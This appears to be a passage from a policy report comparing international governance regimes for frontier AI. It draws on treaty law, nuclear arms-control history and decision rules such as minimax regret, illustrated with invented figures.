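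### Five sources of conflict

One regime may require what another forbids. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged countries to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so countries that followed the protocol worked against their climate agreements. Cihon and colleagues point out that no body had authority over both sets of agreements, and governments took decades to correct the mistake with an amendment.

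Country certification could similarly conflict with trade law. Its members would ban imports of products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, but the World Trade Organization (WTO) requires its members to treat one another equally. A state that belonged to both could defend the ban under a trade law exception, such as the one for national security, but might not win.

Two regimes can be run together if a single course of action satisfies both. Rules that differ only in strictness therefore don't conflict. If one regime requires a developer to file an entry in a registry and another requires it to wait for permission before training, the developer can file and then wait. The two would conflict if the registry's treaty guaranteed that a developer may start training as soon as it has filed, because a state that made the developer wait would break the treaty.

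A monopoly conflicts with national programmes because both claim the right to build the same models. The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium would enforce its claim by prohibiting others from building them. The allied partnership that Belfield proposes could get nearly the same result without banning anyone. In the partnership's fourth phase, chipmakers would sell it their most advanced chips preferentially, and perhaps eventually exclusively. Licensed companies would get the chips only after the partnership had trained its model on them. A national licensing authority would keep its legal power over frontier training but would have almost no applicants, because companies could not get the hardware in time. Governments therefore need to check supply contracts as well as treaties for exclusive rights.

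Secrecy rules can block the disclosure that another regime depends on. Belfield wants his partnership to be secure against theft by hostile states. In 2024 he wrote that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels set out by RAND, an American research institute. The highest levels could mean vetting employees' finances and families and having them work in windowless rooms without their own phones. Yet he also suggests that the partnership could become a main site for inspections that reassure adversaries, which would let in the people the security rules are meant to keep out.

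Belfield's answer is to share redacted test results and use remote checks that reveal nothing about the model. This could work for verifying the date and size of a training run. Verifying the model's dangers would be harder, because the evidence may be in the details that officials redact. A smaller version of this problem already exists in the United States, where a classified test determines which models the voluntary federal process covers. If a registry required members to file the results of such tests, American officials would have to disclose secrets.

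A state may also refuse to join one regime unless other states drop another. Roberts and colleagues report that at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said American export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation on governing AI. If China made its cooperation conditional on ending such controls, governments could not have both a chip agreement aimed at China and a registry with Chinese entries. As reported, the delegate did not go that far. States can complain without intending to withhold cooperation, so a government that treats every complaint as a condition will make concessions that nobody demanded.

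Finally, two regimes may need the same scarce people. In the earlier calculation, licensing all 107 notable models of 2025 would have taken about 88 full-time testers. Suppose an inspection agency needs 60 more and only 120 qualified people are available. The two regimes are then 28 testers short, and if neither can do its job with fewer, they cannot be run together until someone trains more. They could avoid the shortage by accepting each other's test results.

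Political attention is harder to share. A minister who spends a year negotiating one treaty has less time for the next, and Cihon and colleagues warn that a campaign for a new central body can draw discussion away from experienced organisations. These conflicts are matters of degree and usually ease with time.

### What treaty law settles

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) provides rules for deciding which of two contradictory treaties applies. Suppose states A, B and C sign an access treaty that requires each to give the others the weights of its frontier models on request. Two years later, A, B and D sign a security treaty that forbids them to pass such weights to any other state. Article 30 of the Convention deals with each pair of states separately.

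| Pair | Treaties they share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both | The later treaty prevails where the two conflict, so they stop exchanging weights |
| A and C | Access treaty | A must give C the weights |
| A and D | Security treaty | A must not give the weights to anyone |
| C and D | Neither | They owe each other nothing under these treaties |

If C asks for A's newest model, A has to break its promise to either C or D. Article 30 doesn't specify which promise A should keep or what it owes the other state. Under Article 27, A cannot use its own laws to excuse the breach. If the breach is serious enough, Article 60 may allow the injured state to suspend its own duties towards A.

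Article 41 allows some members of a treaty to change it among themselves. A and B could use it to stop exchanging weights with each other, unless the access treaty prohibits this. They would have to notify C, leave its rights intact and respect the purpose of the treaty, so they could not use Article 41 to end C's access. They would need C's agreement to end the access treaty completely. Under Article 59, an earlier treaty ends if all its members join a later one on the same subject and the two cannot operate together.

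Drafters can prevent much of this. If a treaty states that it is subject to another, Article 30 gives priority to the other. A registry treaty could therefore state that it does not affect any member's right to require a licence. This would remove a contradiction between legal duties, but it would not persuade a state that will join only if licensing ends.

The rules have other gaps. They apply only to treaties on the same subject, and lawyers could dispute whether a chip trade agreement and an AI safety agreement share one. They don't cover company promises or political declarations such as the Call for Control. They also don't oblige anyone to join a regime, supply testers or reveal secrets that no treaty requires them to reveal. Of the five sources of conflict, treaty law deals well only with contradictory duties, and with exclusive authority when a treaty grants it.

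### The redesign test

Before governments accept that they must choose, they should find the exact term that causes the conflict and try to separate the regimes in four ways:

- **By task.** One regime can record or advise while the other decides. Cihon and colleagues mention a proposal to split the rules for military AI into separate treaties on testing, liability and limits on use, so that powerful states could accept at least some of them.
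- **By level.** A national regulator can see full test results and send an international body only a summary. Levels can also refer to the size of the model. Miotti and Wasil's plan combines regulation with a monopoly in this way, by reserving only the largest training runs for a consortium.
- **By membership.** Different states can join different regimes. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change did not bind some large emitters, but a separate partnership led by the United States obtained non-binding commitments from them.
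- **By time.** One regime can start when the other ends, or confidential entries can become public a year after a model's release.

A redesign passes only if each regime still achieves the minimum that governments set for it and the states whose participation it needs accept the change. Dividing a monopoly by membership fails because it leaves a competitor outside, which ends the monopoly. Dividing by task can fail less visibly. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) expects cooperation on commercial AI to develop separately from states' secret programmes, though his argument is conceptual and offers little evidence. Such a split would let both kinds of rules operate, but the state programmes would fall outside the stricter ones.

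### The Multilateral Force and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the 1960s, the United States tried to combine two nuclear plans and eventually gave up one of them. In December 1960 it proposed a nuclear force run jointly by NATO members, which became known as the Multilateral Force. Kustnetsov's *The Multilateral Force debates* describes the original offer as five submarines carrying 80 Polaris missiles, on condition that the Europeans found a way to manage them. By 1963 the plan had changed to surface ships with crews of mixed nationality. The United States wanted to reassure allies who doubted its protection, and to give West Germany enough of a say in nuclear strategy that it would not seek its own bomb.

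The United States also wanted a treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. American diplomats saw no conflict between the two aims. The *North Atlantic Council meetings on Non-Profileration 1964/1965* record that the American representative at a disarmament conference called the force compatible with "non-dissemination", the term then in use. In April 1963, Soviet diplomats saw an early American draft of the treaty, with a note that preserved NATO's right to create such a force.

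The Soviet Union saw the force as West Germany's first step towards a bomb. Its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, predicted that West Germany would press for majority voting and so remove the American veto over the weapons. In the autumn of 1963 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kennedy that Moscow would sign a treaty if Washington dropped the force (Alberque 2017, *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*).

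American officials often wondered whether Soviet objections to the proposed NATO nuclear force were genuine or meant to divide the alliance. In September 1965 the Soviet Union proposed wording that would have denied non-nuclear states any part in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons. Spurgeon Keeny, a member of the US National Security Council staff, feared that this would outlaw NATO's existing arrangements, under which the United States kept control of its weapons in Europe until the president released them. But he also thought Moscow might drop the wording if Washington gave up the force.

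The trade divided nuclear sharing into what American officials called "hardware", meaning jointly run ships and missiles, and "software", meaning consultation, planning and training. NATO's defence ministers began building a committee for the software in 1965. In June 1966 Dobrynin said that neither NATO's existing arrangements nor closer consultation concerned the Soviet government. That September the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, told President Johnson that nobody expected a hardware solution any longer. That month, American and Soviet negotiators spent a week in New York working out language for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968.

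Other accounts agree on what was at issue. Brands (2007), in *Non-Proliferation and the Dynamics of the Middle Cold War*, puts the conflict between a treaty and NATO's plans at the centre of the talks, and CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) says that the two powers worked out a bilateral agreement on that conflict between 1964 and 1966. It is less clear how much the United States gave up, because the plan for the force may already have been failing. Alberque writes that the force failed for political, military and technical reasons. France opposed it, Britain proposed a rival force, and Johnson stopped pressing the allies in December 1964, almost two years before the deal.

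Alberque headed NATO's arms control section when he wrote his paper, which defends the alliance's view that the treaty permits its nuclear sharing arrangements. Russia has disputed this since 2014, and PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) notes that nuclear sharing is raised increasingly often in reviews of the treaty. A compromise that depends on how both sides read a few words can break down half a century later.

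The Americans may have been right that a force under their veto would not spread nuclear weapons, but this made little difference because the treaty needed a Soviet signature and Moscow did not believe them. The case also suggests how to tell when a government's condition is serious. The Soviet Union made the same demand in public and in private for about three years, under two leaders, and eventually said what it would accept instead.

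### When licensing and a registry conflict

Licensing and a registry normally help each other. A developer can fill in one form, which the national regulator treats as a licence application and forwards to the registry. The regulator later adds its decision to the registry entry, so other countries learn which models it has refused. The registry can also alert the regulator to foreign models before their developers apply to sell them.

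A licensing regime and a registry conflict if the registry's treaty guarantees developers the right to train once they have filed, or if licensing law keeps secret the information the registry requires. They also conflict if they need the same officials and there are too few of them, or if a state whose participation is necessary will join the registry only if licensing ends. Better drafting can solve the legal problems and recruitment can solve the staff shortage, but the state's condition for joining is a matter for negotiation.

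The following example is invented. A group of states shares a single market, in which nobody may sell a frontier model without a licence. The group hosts few frontier developers, and nearly all the others work in a handful of large states outside it. The group wants these large states to join an international registry. The large states agree to register all their models, but only if the group drops the licence requirement for those models.

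The large states understandably prefer a registry to licensing. A licence would let foreign officials delay products from these states' companies and demand to see how the models work, while a registry entry requires only a form with basic facts. The group could still license its own developers, but that would cover only a small part of frontier AI development.

The group could keep its licences and do without the large states. Its regulators could then refuse a dangerous model, but they would learn about most models only when a company applied to sell them, and might never hear of an accident during training abroad. If the group accepted the offer, it would learn about declared training runs from the start but would lose the power to keep the resulting models out of its market.

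This is a real conflict only if the registry cannot work without the large states. By the UN panel's count, a registry without the United States and China would have missed 94 of the 107 notable models of 2025, or 88%. The group should then try each of the four divisions:

| Division | What the group could offer | Why it fails in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | License particular uses, such as running hospitals or power grids, and leave the models alone | The large states regard this as the same licence under another name |
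| Level | Accept licences that the large states issue to their own developers | The large states have no licensing laws |
| Membership | Let some members keep their licences and stay out of the registry | In a single market, a model on sale in one member country is on sale in all |
| Time | Join the registry now and bring licences back after three years | The large states demand a permanent promise |

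With all four closed, the group has to choose. A real group would be unlucky to find them all closed. It should put each offer to the large states in writing, because their public speeches may not show what they would accept.

NATO's experience suggests one more offer. The allies gave up shared weapons and got a permanent place in nuclear planning. The group could likewise drop its licences in return for seeing test results before each release and having time to object. This would make the registry more useful, but the group would still lose the power to block a model.

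### The six regimes in pairs

The table rates every pair of regimes by their usual terms. "Yes" means governments can run both with ordinary coordination. "Depends" means a particular term or a state's reaction could make them incompatible. "No" means they conflict by design, at least for the most advanced models. The table treats the last regime, a joint project, as a monopoly because a project that leaves others free to compete can coexist with any of the other five regimes if it has enough staff and its secrecy rules allow the necessary checks.

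| Pair | Compatible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and registry | Depends | They share information easily, but a necessary state may join the registry only if members drop licences |
| Licensing and certification | Yes | Certification can require each state to have a licensing system |
| Licensing and inspection with a chip agreement | Depends | Inspectors can check that regulators do their job, unless national secrecy laws keep them out |
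| Licensing and limits on development | Yes | States can enforce the limits through licences, if the treaty's order to pause overrides a national permit |
| Licensing and monopoly | No | Both claim authority over who may train the most advanced models |
| Registry and certification | Depends | Entries help auditors, but states that face trade bans for failing an audit may stop filing |
| Registry and inspection with a chip agreement | Depends | Inspectors can compare entries with chip records, but states that cannot buy chips may refuse to file |
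| Registry and limits on development | Depends | Entries show which runs need tests, but developers may file less honestly if an entry can lead to a pause |
| Registry and monopoly | Yes | The registry can list the monopoly's models and everyone else's smaller ones |
| Certification and inspection with a chip agreement | Yes | They duplicate some audits, which one body could carry out for both |
| Certification and limits on development | Depends | A certificate promises access to markets, so it needs an exception for models that testers have paused |
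| Certification and monopoly | No | Certification leaves frontier developers under national regulators, and a monopoly removes those developers |
| Inspection with a chip agreement and limits on development | Yes | Inspectors supply the measurements that the limits need, though both compete for skilled staff |
| Inspection with a chip agreement and monopoly | Depends | Inspectors can look for secret stocks of chips, but states that kept the rules in order to buy chips would lose access to the best ones |
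| Limits on development and monopoly | No | Limits let any developer train a model that passes its tests, while a monopoly lets only one organisation train |

All three pairs that conflict by design involve a monopoly, and even those can work together if the monopoly begins at a higher threshold than the other regime. The other conflicts come from particular terms or from how states react. A government that is told two of these regimes are incompatible should therefore ask which term causes the conflict and who insists on it.

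Three regimes can also conflict even when any two of them are compatible. Any two of licensing, an inspection agency and a treaty limiting development can be run together, but all three need testers, and a country with enough testers for two may not have enough for all three.

### One central body or several

If regimes interfere with one another, one solution might be a single organisation with authority over all of them. Cihon and colleagues looked for evidence on this in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. They define centralisation as putting a subject under one umbrella body, and treat it as a matter of degree.

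The WTO is an example of a powerful central body. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. A central body also saves money, because it needs only one staff of experts, whereas several bodies would compete for them, and small countries have fewer meetings to attend.

However, large organisations take a long time to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The comparison shows that more members and more difficult subjects slow negotiations, but it is weak evidence about centralisation itself because both rounds took place within the same trade system.

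A central body is also a single target for lobbyists, and its failure could discredit better proposals. It may have to weaken its rules to attract every important state. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change limited its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left.

Forum shopping can help or harm. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property out of a UN trade body and eventually into the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines got their ban by leaving a slow forum for a new one. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than none. They recommend first monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, work together and fill gaps, and then deciding whether to centralise.

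Roberts and colleagues propose strengthening the existing regime complex through shared goals, information sharing and ways to settle disputes, and creating new bodies mainly to fill gaps. They argue that rivalry between states makes a powerful new institution unlikely, and that each new body adds to the fragmentation. They cite climate policy as a precedent. After the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009, governments relied less on one central agreement and more on action by states, cities and companies, with a scientific panel to inform them. For AI, they suggest that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, could supply expert guidance for now, perhaps at the request of the G20.

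Members of a loose network can break their promises, a weakness of this approach that Roberts and colleagues partly acknowledge. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to put it into practice. OECD rankings might embarrass a government into writing better rules, but they would not stop a dangerous training run.

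Belfield disagrees with Roberts and colleagues partly because they are writing about different subjects. Roberts and colleagues consider AI policy as a whole, including bias and facial recognition, and argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to nuclear material. Belfield writes only about frontier training, which depends on chips that very few companies can make. Both arguments are persuasive on their own subjects, because one agency could not sensibly govern every use of AI but might govern a few dozen very large training runs.

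Belfield describes his four institutions as "intersecting and reinforcing", which fits three of them well. National rules give the inspection agency something to check, and the agency's certificate gives a country access to chips, which is a reason to keep the rules. The fourth, an allied partnership, fits less well. It would exclude adversaries and could eventually buy up all the newest chips, so a country such as China could comply with every rule and still not get those chips. Belfield expects adversaries to criticise the partnership as they criticise export controls. The four institutions would reinforce one another among allies, but the partnership could remove a rival's main reason to accept the other three.

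Whether centralisation helps depends on the source of the conflict. A central body could rewrite contradictory duties, share out scarce testers and set one rule for confidential information, but it could do little about a state that refuses to join unless others give something up. In the invented example, the large states would make the same demand of a central organisation, and they might demand more, because joining would mean accepting all of its rules. Separate bodies would let them join a registry without signing up to anything else, although in this example they want a concession even for that.

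## Criteria for choosing

Governments cannot choose between conflicting regimes just by asking which is stronger. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, warn that a single scale from weak to strong is misleading because it merges several features. A registry with American and Chinese members would be weak, since it could not stop a model, but it would reach many more developers than a strict licensing law in a country that has none.

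### Where the criteria come from

Koremenos and colleagues describe institutions by five features: who may join, which issues the rules cover, how much of the work one central body does, who controls decisions, and how easily the rules can change. They chose these partly because outsiders can measure them. They aim to explain why states build the institutions they do, and none of the five features is good or bad in itself. For example, a wide membership helps a regime that has to find every large training run, but hinders one that has to agree on a new threshold every few months.

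Trager and colleagues, writing specifically about AI, present many design choices as trade-offs. Private bodies tend to act faster than intergovernmental ones but have less legitimacy. ICANN, the non-profit that manages internet domain names, does its job well, yet states that want more influence over it complain that nobody supervises it properly. Powerful states may refuse to join a regime unless they get extra votes or permanent seats, but these privileges are less fair to other states. Strict enforcement makes a regime more robust but takes more political will at the start.

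The Future of Life Institute uses a checklist that divides international governance into seven building blocks: red lines, safety standards, technical cooperation, emergency response, benefit sharing, compliance mechanisms and institutional arrangements. It rates each existing initiative's work on each block as nonexistent, insufficient or sufficient. The institute made its comparison before the UN's scientific panel had started work, and found no initiative that covered emergency response or compliance.

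A checklist is good for finding gaps but less useful for choosing between rival regimes, because it records what an agreement contains, not what the agreement achieves or costs, and these can differ widely. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others that Trager and colleagues cite, found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to succeed. The institute's seven blocks also leave out how soon a regime could start and how much power it would put in a few hands.

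### Eight criteria and how to measure them

The table combines these approaches. The last column assumes that each regime works as its designers intend.

| Criterion | Definition | What to measure | Regimes it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction of severe risk | How much less likely or less damaging a catastrophe becomes, compared with having no regime | Dangerous models that officials stopped or made developers fix | Limits on development, licensing, monopoly |
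| Coverage | The share of frontier AI development that the regime reaches | The share of notable models that come from member states | A registry that includes the United States and China |
| Verifiability | How well one party can check that another complies | The share of the rules that inspectors can check with tools available now | National licensing; a monopoly, while frontier training needs many chips |
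| Speed of entry into force | How soon the rules bind the states that the regime needs | Months from the first talks to entry into force in similar cases | National licensing; a registry among willing states |
| Lost benefits of AI | Useful AI that people get late or never because of the regime | Days of delay for each model; users cut off | Registry, joint research |
| Fairness and say | Whether states without frontier developers share in the benefits and the decisions | Their seats and votes; the money, computing and access they receive | An inspection agency that also helps its members |
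| Danger of concentrated power | The harm that a state, company or organisation could do by misusing the regime | How many independent parties must agree to a major decision; whether anyone can appeal | Registry, certification |
| Ease of revision | How quickly members can change the rules when AI changes | Votes and months needed to move the compute threshold | National licensing, if the regulator sets the threshold |

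Risk reduction matters most and is the hardest to measure, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a severe AI accident is 2% a year without any regime and 1% with a good one. The chance of ten years without an accident is then 82% without the regime and 90% with it, so governments would learn very little from an accident-free decade about whether the regime works. They have to rely on intermediate evidence, such as faults that testers found and developers then fixed.

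Lost benefits are easier to count. In the earlier calculation, licensing one model took six testers 30 working days. If the developer has to wait until they finish, its users get the model six weeks late, whereas a registry adds no delay. Some of the six-week delay may be worthwhile if the testers find a fault that would have harmed those users.

The size of the central organisation is a poor measure of concentrated power. Koremenos and colleagues treat centralisation and control as separate matters, and suggest looking at voting rules to assess control. An international body can collect every country's figures without gaining any power over those countries, and a registry could do the same, but a body that can halt development does have power over them. In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international body with authority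 to slow frontier development "when needed", according to the Future of Life Institute's *What does global governance of AI look like?* How far such a body would concentrate power depends on who would decide that the need had arisen, and by what vote.

The measurement also needs a baseline, which is the situation with no regime, where a few companies and two governments already hold most of the power over frontier AI. A new organisation might reduce that concentration or add to it. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues for several centres of effort because they protect against failure at any single point, which is a reason to divide the work between bodies.

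Making rules easy to revise also has a drawback. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, Schiff (2026) points out that companies want stable rules and clear definitions, but that stable rules go out of date. European officials had worked on AI for years but were largely unprepared when generative AI became popular in late 2022. They adapted the AI Act while it was still a draft, and Schiff expects changes to be harder now that it is law. International bodies can be even slower to change. Koremenos and colleagues note that the founders of the United Nations kept Germany and Japan off the Security Council in 1944–45, and that neither country has been able to reverse the decision.

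Measurement can also distort a choice. Schiff observes that narrow goals are easier to quantify but leave out harms that no single system or company causes. Dropping fairness because it is hard to measure in effect gives it no weight.

### Minimum conditions and trade-offs

Whoever chooses a regime has to say openly which criteria are minimum conditions. Failing any of these rules out a regime, whatever its other merits. The other criteria can be traded off, so a good result on one makes up for a poor result on another.

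A test by the Harvard scholar Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, consists entirely of minimum conditions. For regulation to serve human rights, he argues, a jurisdiction must have all of the following:

- governance reach, which is the practical ability to enforce rules on the main developers and users of AI;
- technological power, meaning that much of the frontier development, computing and data falls under its authority;
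- a commitment to human rights that restrains both the state and the market.

Risse finds that China has reach and technological power but puts Communist Party control above rights. The United States has the most technological power but only weak, fragmented rules. The European Union has the most serious commitment to rights, but American and Chinese companies build most of the models it regulates. Risse stresses that each meets at most two of the conditions. He has written elsewhere about America's failings on rights.

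The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide complicates Risse's view of the United States. The US government can evidently stop a model when it wants to. But it acted through export controls, without general rules that a developer could have read beforehand, so Risse could reasonably say that the order showed power rather than governance.

Risse's test is useful for showing what each of the three blocs should reform. It is less useful to a government that has to choose now, because all three blocs fail the test and it doesn't rank them. Risse acknowledges that countries outside the blocs face real disadvantages whichever one they side with. To decide which disadvantages to accept, such a country needs criteria that it is willing to trade off against one another.

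Another reason to include rights among the minimum conditions is that the tools that verify an AI agreement also show who is using computers and for what. A government that checks the identity of every large cloud customer could use the records against its critics, and none of the eight criteria fully covers this risk. A group of states could require its members to use such records only to oversee AI.

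Minimum conditions should be few, because each one can eliminate every option. If negotiators would accept slightly less of a condition in exchange for a regime that prevented twice as many accidents, the condition is tradable and should not be a minimum. Each minimum should include a figure, such as finding nine out of ten undeclared training runs above the threshold, because governments can argue for years about what "adequate verification" means.

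### The 1963 test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban, but they disagreed over verification. Western governments held that a ban without strict verification would set a bad precedent for later arms control, according to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), which draws on interviews with people involved.

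Underground nuclear tests were hard to verify because they shake the earth much as earthquakes do, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three visits a year would be enough and that more would amount to spying. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections and the United States 20. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer. By then both countries had resumed testing.

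In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets came away believing Washington would accept two to four inspections a year, and in December Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to accept. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten. Dean's aide confirmed the higher figures, but Soviet negotiators kept citing the lower ones, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, while the Soviets were offering two or three.

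Soviet and American scientists had approved the idea of automatic earthquake recorders, known as "black boxes", but this did not settle the disagreement over inspections. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told him that the boxes could not replace inspections because scientists knew too little about earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Kennedy also told Khrushchev that the two or three stations on offer were far too few.

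When talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev refused any inspections. The negotiators turned to an Anglo-American draft from the previous August, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections. The three governments signed on 5 August, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October, 87 days after the talks began.

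In effect, the Western governments treated verifiability as a minimum condition and accepted narrower coverage to get it. If they had insisted on both, there would have been no treaty. They had much less success with the number of inspections. Their demand fell from 20 to seven in under three years, which made it look like a bargaining position and may have encouraged Moscow to wait for a lower number.

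EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* says that the treaty reduced radioactive pollution of the atmosphere but that underground testing increased. In the month of the signing, American agencies began preparing a series of more powerful underground tests. The treaty limited fallout but did little to stop the development of new weapons, so its score on risk reduction depends on which of these a government wanted to stop.

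States could narrow an AI treaty to what inspectors can verify. Inspectors can count chips but cannot yet measure the computation those chips perform, so a treaty might limit the size of computing sites without limiting training runs. Developers could respond by linking many small sites, if distributed training works at that scale. Before narrowing a treaty this way, negotiators should estimate how much of the dangerous work could move to activities the treaty would not cover.

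### Counting the same thing twice

Schiff warns that his five dimensions of AI governance are highly entangled. The eight criteria are also entangled, so anyone who treats them as separate will count some advantages twice.

Coverage is the clearest case. In the example of licensing against a registry, suppose that licensing reaches 40% of frontier development and cuts the severe risk from what it reaches by 30%. The registry reaches 90% but cuts that risk by only 10%. If all development is equally risky, then

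licensing: 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% less risk overall,

registry: 0.90 × 0.10 = 9% less risk overall.

Licensing is ahead. The registry's 9% already includes its 90% coverage, so awarding separate marks for coverage would count it twice and could reverse the result. These figures are illustrative.

Coverage can overlap with risk reduction as a criterion. To check for this, evaluators can ask whether they would still prefer the regime with more coverage if two regimes reduced risk by exactly the same amount. If they would, they should name the reason and can list it as a separate criterion. The reason might be that companies compete on equal terms when the same rules bind all of them. If they have no such reason, coverage belongs only in the estimate of risk reduction.

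Governments can usually count speed as part of risk reduction. If they estimate the reduction over a fixed ten years, a regime that takes four years to start has only six years to work, so the estimate already reflects the delay. Verifiability also affects how much risk a rule removes, since developers can ignore a rule that nobody checks, but it has separate value because it reassures rivals. The simplest way to avoid counting it twice is to require a minimum level of verifiability and give no further marks for exceeding it.

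Governments are left with five criteria to weigh against one another: risk reduction, lost benefits, fairness, concentration of power and ease of revision. They still need to measure the other three, because the estimate of risk reduction depends on them.

### Whose interests count

The results also depend on whose gains and losses the chooser includes. A government could count only its own citizens, everyone in the states that join, or everyone the regime affects. Koremenos and colleagues assume that states design institutions to advance their own goals. That is a reasonable prediction of how governments will behave, but it doesn't establish whom they ought to count.

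The assessment of a measure can depend heavily on whose interests are counted. For example, the American order of June 2026 was aimed only at foreign nationals. An official who counted only American interests could have seen little harm in its intended effects beyond Anthropic's lost sales and the disruption to its foreign staff. Someone who counted everyone's interests would also have included the harm to every customer abroad.

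Fairness can also be counted twice, though less obviously. The Future of Life Institute expects many countries without frontier developers to join a regime only if they receive a share of AI's benefits. If a government values fairness only because it attracts members, that effect is already counted under coverage and should not be scored separately. If the people of those countries matter for their own sake, fairness remains a separate criterion even when their governments would have joined anyway.

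The choice of regime also affects who gets a seat on its governing body. The IAEA reserves places on its board for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues think a similar rule might persuade the leading AI states to take part, though they would balance it by giving other states a voice. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives equal votes to environmental, social and economic chambers. The IAEA's rule would give the most influence to the states whose companies create most of the risk, but those states might stay away from a regime that used the council's rule.

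Ministers answer to their own voters, so no method will make them give foreigners' interests the same weight as their citizens'. But they can compare the regimes twice, once for their own country and once for everyone affected, and publish both results. If the same regime comes out ahead both times, they need not settle whose interests count. If the results differ, ministers should have to explain whose losses they are leaving out.

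## Comparing two regimes with numbers

Once a group of states has settled on its criteria, it can estimate what each regime would achieve. In the running example, the large states will register their models only if the group drops its licences, so the group has to choose between licensing and a registry. The figures for both regimes are invented and replace the ones used earlier to show double counting. They cover a single period and ignore how gains build up over several years.

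### Coverage multiplied by reduction

A regime's effect on severe risk depends on how much development it reaches and how much safer it makes each developer it reaches:

effect = coverage × reduction per covered developer.

Suppose the group's licences reach 60% of frontier development, because many foreign companies want to sell in its market, and cut the risk from each of those developers by 50%. The registry reaches 95% of development but cuts the risk from each developer by only 20%, since it cannot stop a model. Then

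licensing: 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% less severe risk,

registry: 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% less severe risk.

However, licensing gives developers a reason to leave. If they move their work and sales elsewhere, the coverage of licensing falls to 30% and its effect to 0.30 × 0.50 = 15%. The registry's effect stays at 19% because the states developers would move to are also members.

The formula assumes that all developers are equally dangerous. If the least careful ones relocate first, licensing will achieve less than 15%, because it will mostly cover developers who were already careful.

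### Four ways to decide

The simplest test is dominance. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. This test needs no probabilities. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that nobody should choose a dominated option. A registry with 80% coverage and the same 20% reduction would achieve a 16% reduction overall, so the registry with 95% coverage dominates it. Neither that registry nor licensing dominates the other, because licensing does better if developers stay and the registry does better if they leave.

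Dominance can mislead if the comparison leaves something out. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) warns analysts not to drop a dominated option before looking at costs. An option that is worse on every benefit may still be much cheaper.

Expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If the probability of relocation is p, licensing has an expected effect of

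30 × (1 − p) + 15 × p = 30 − 15p.

Licensing and the registry both reduce risk by 19% on average when the probability of relocation, p, is 11/15, or about 73%. Licensing is therefore the better choice unless relocation is more than 73% likely. At a probability of 40%, for example, licensing would reduce risk by 24% on average. Comparing expected values is defensible when the group has some basis for the probability, such as what companies did after earlier laws.

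When nobody can defend a probability, the group can compare regrets. An option's regret is how much less it achieves than the best option would have achieved in the same situation.

| Regime (invented figures) | Effect if developers stay | Effect if they relocate | Regret if they stay | Regret if they relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 30% | 15% | 0 points | 4 points |
| Registry | 19% | 19% | 11 points | 0 points |

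Under the minimax regret rule, the group chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Licensing could turn out at most 4 points worse than the registry, while the registry could turn out up to 11 points worse than licensing, so the rule favours licensing.

People often confuse minimax regret with maximin, which compares only the worst results. Maximin favours the registry, whose worst result is 19%, over licensing, whose worst result is 15%. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners may prefer minimax regret. If every option does badly in one disaster scenario, maximin may base the decision on a tiny difference in that scenario. They compared the two rules on random problems with two scenarios and three options, and minimax regret led to average costs about 4% lower.

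Climate researchers use minimax regret on a much larger scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) describes a test of 100 policies, each the best for one of 100 possible states of the world. The researchers calculated the regret of every policy in every state, 10,000 values in all, and chose the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

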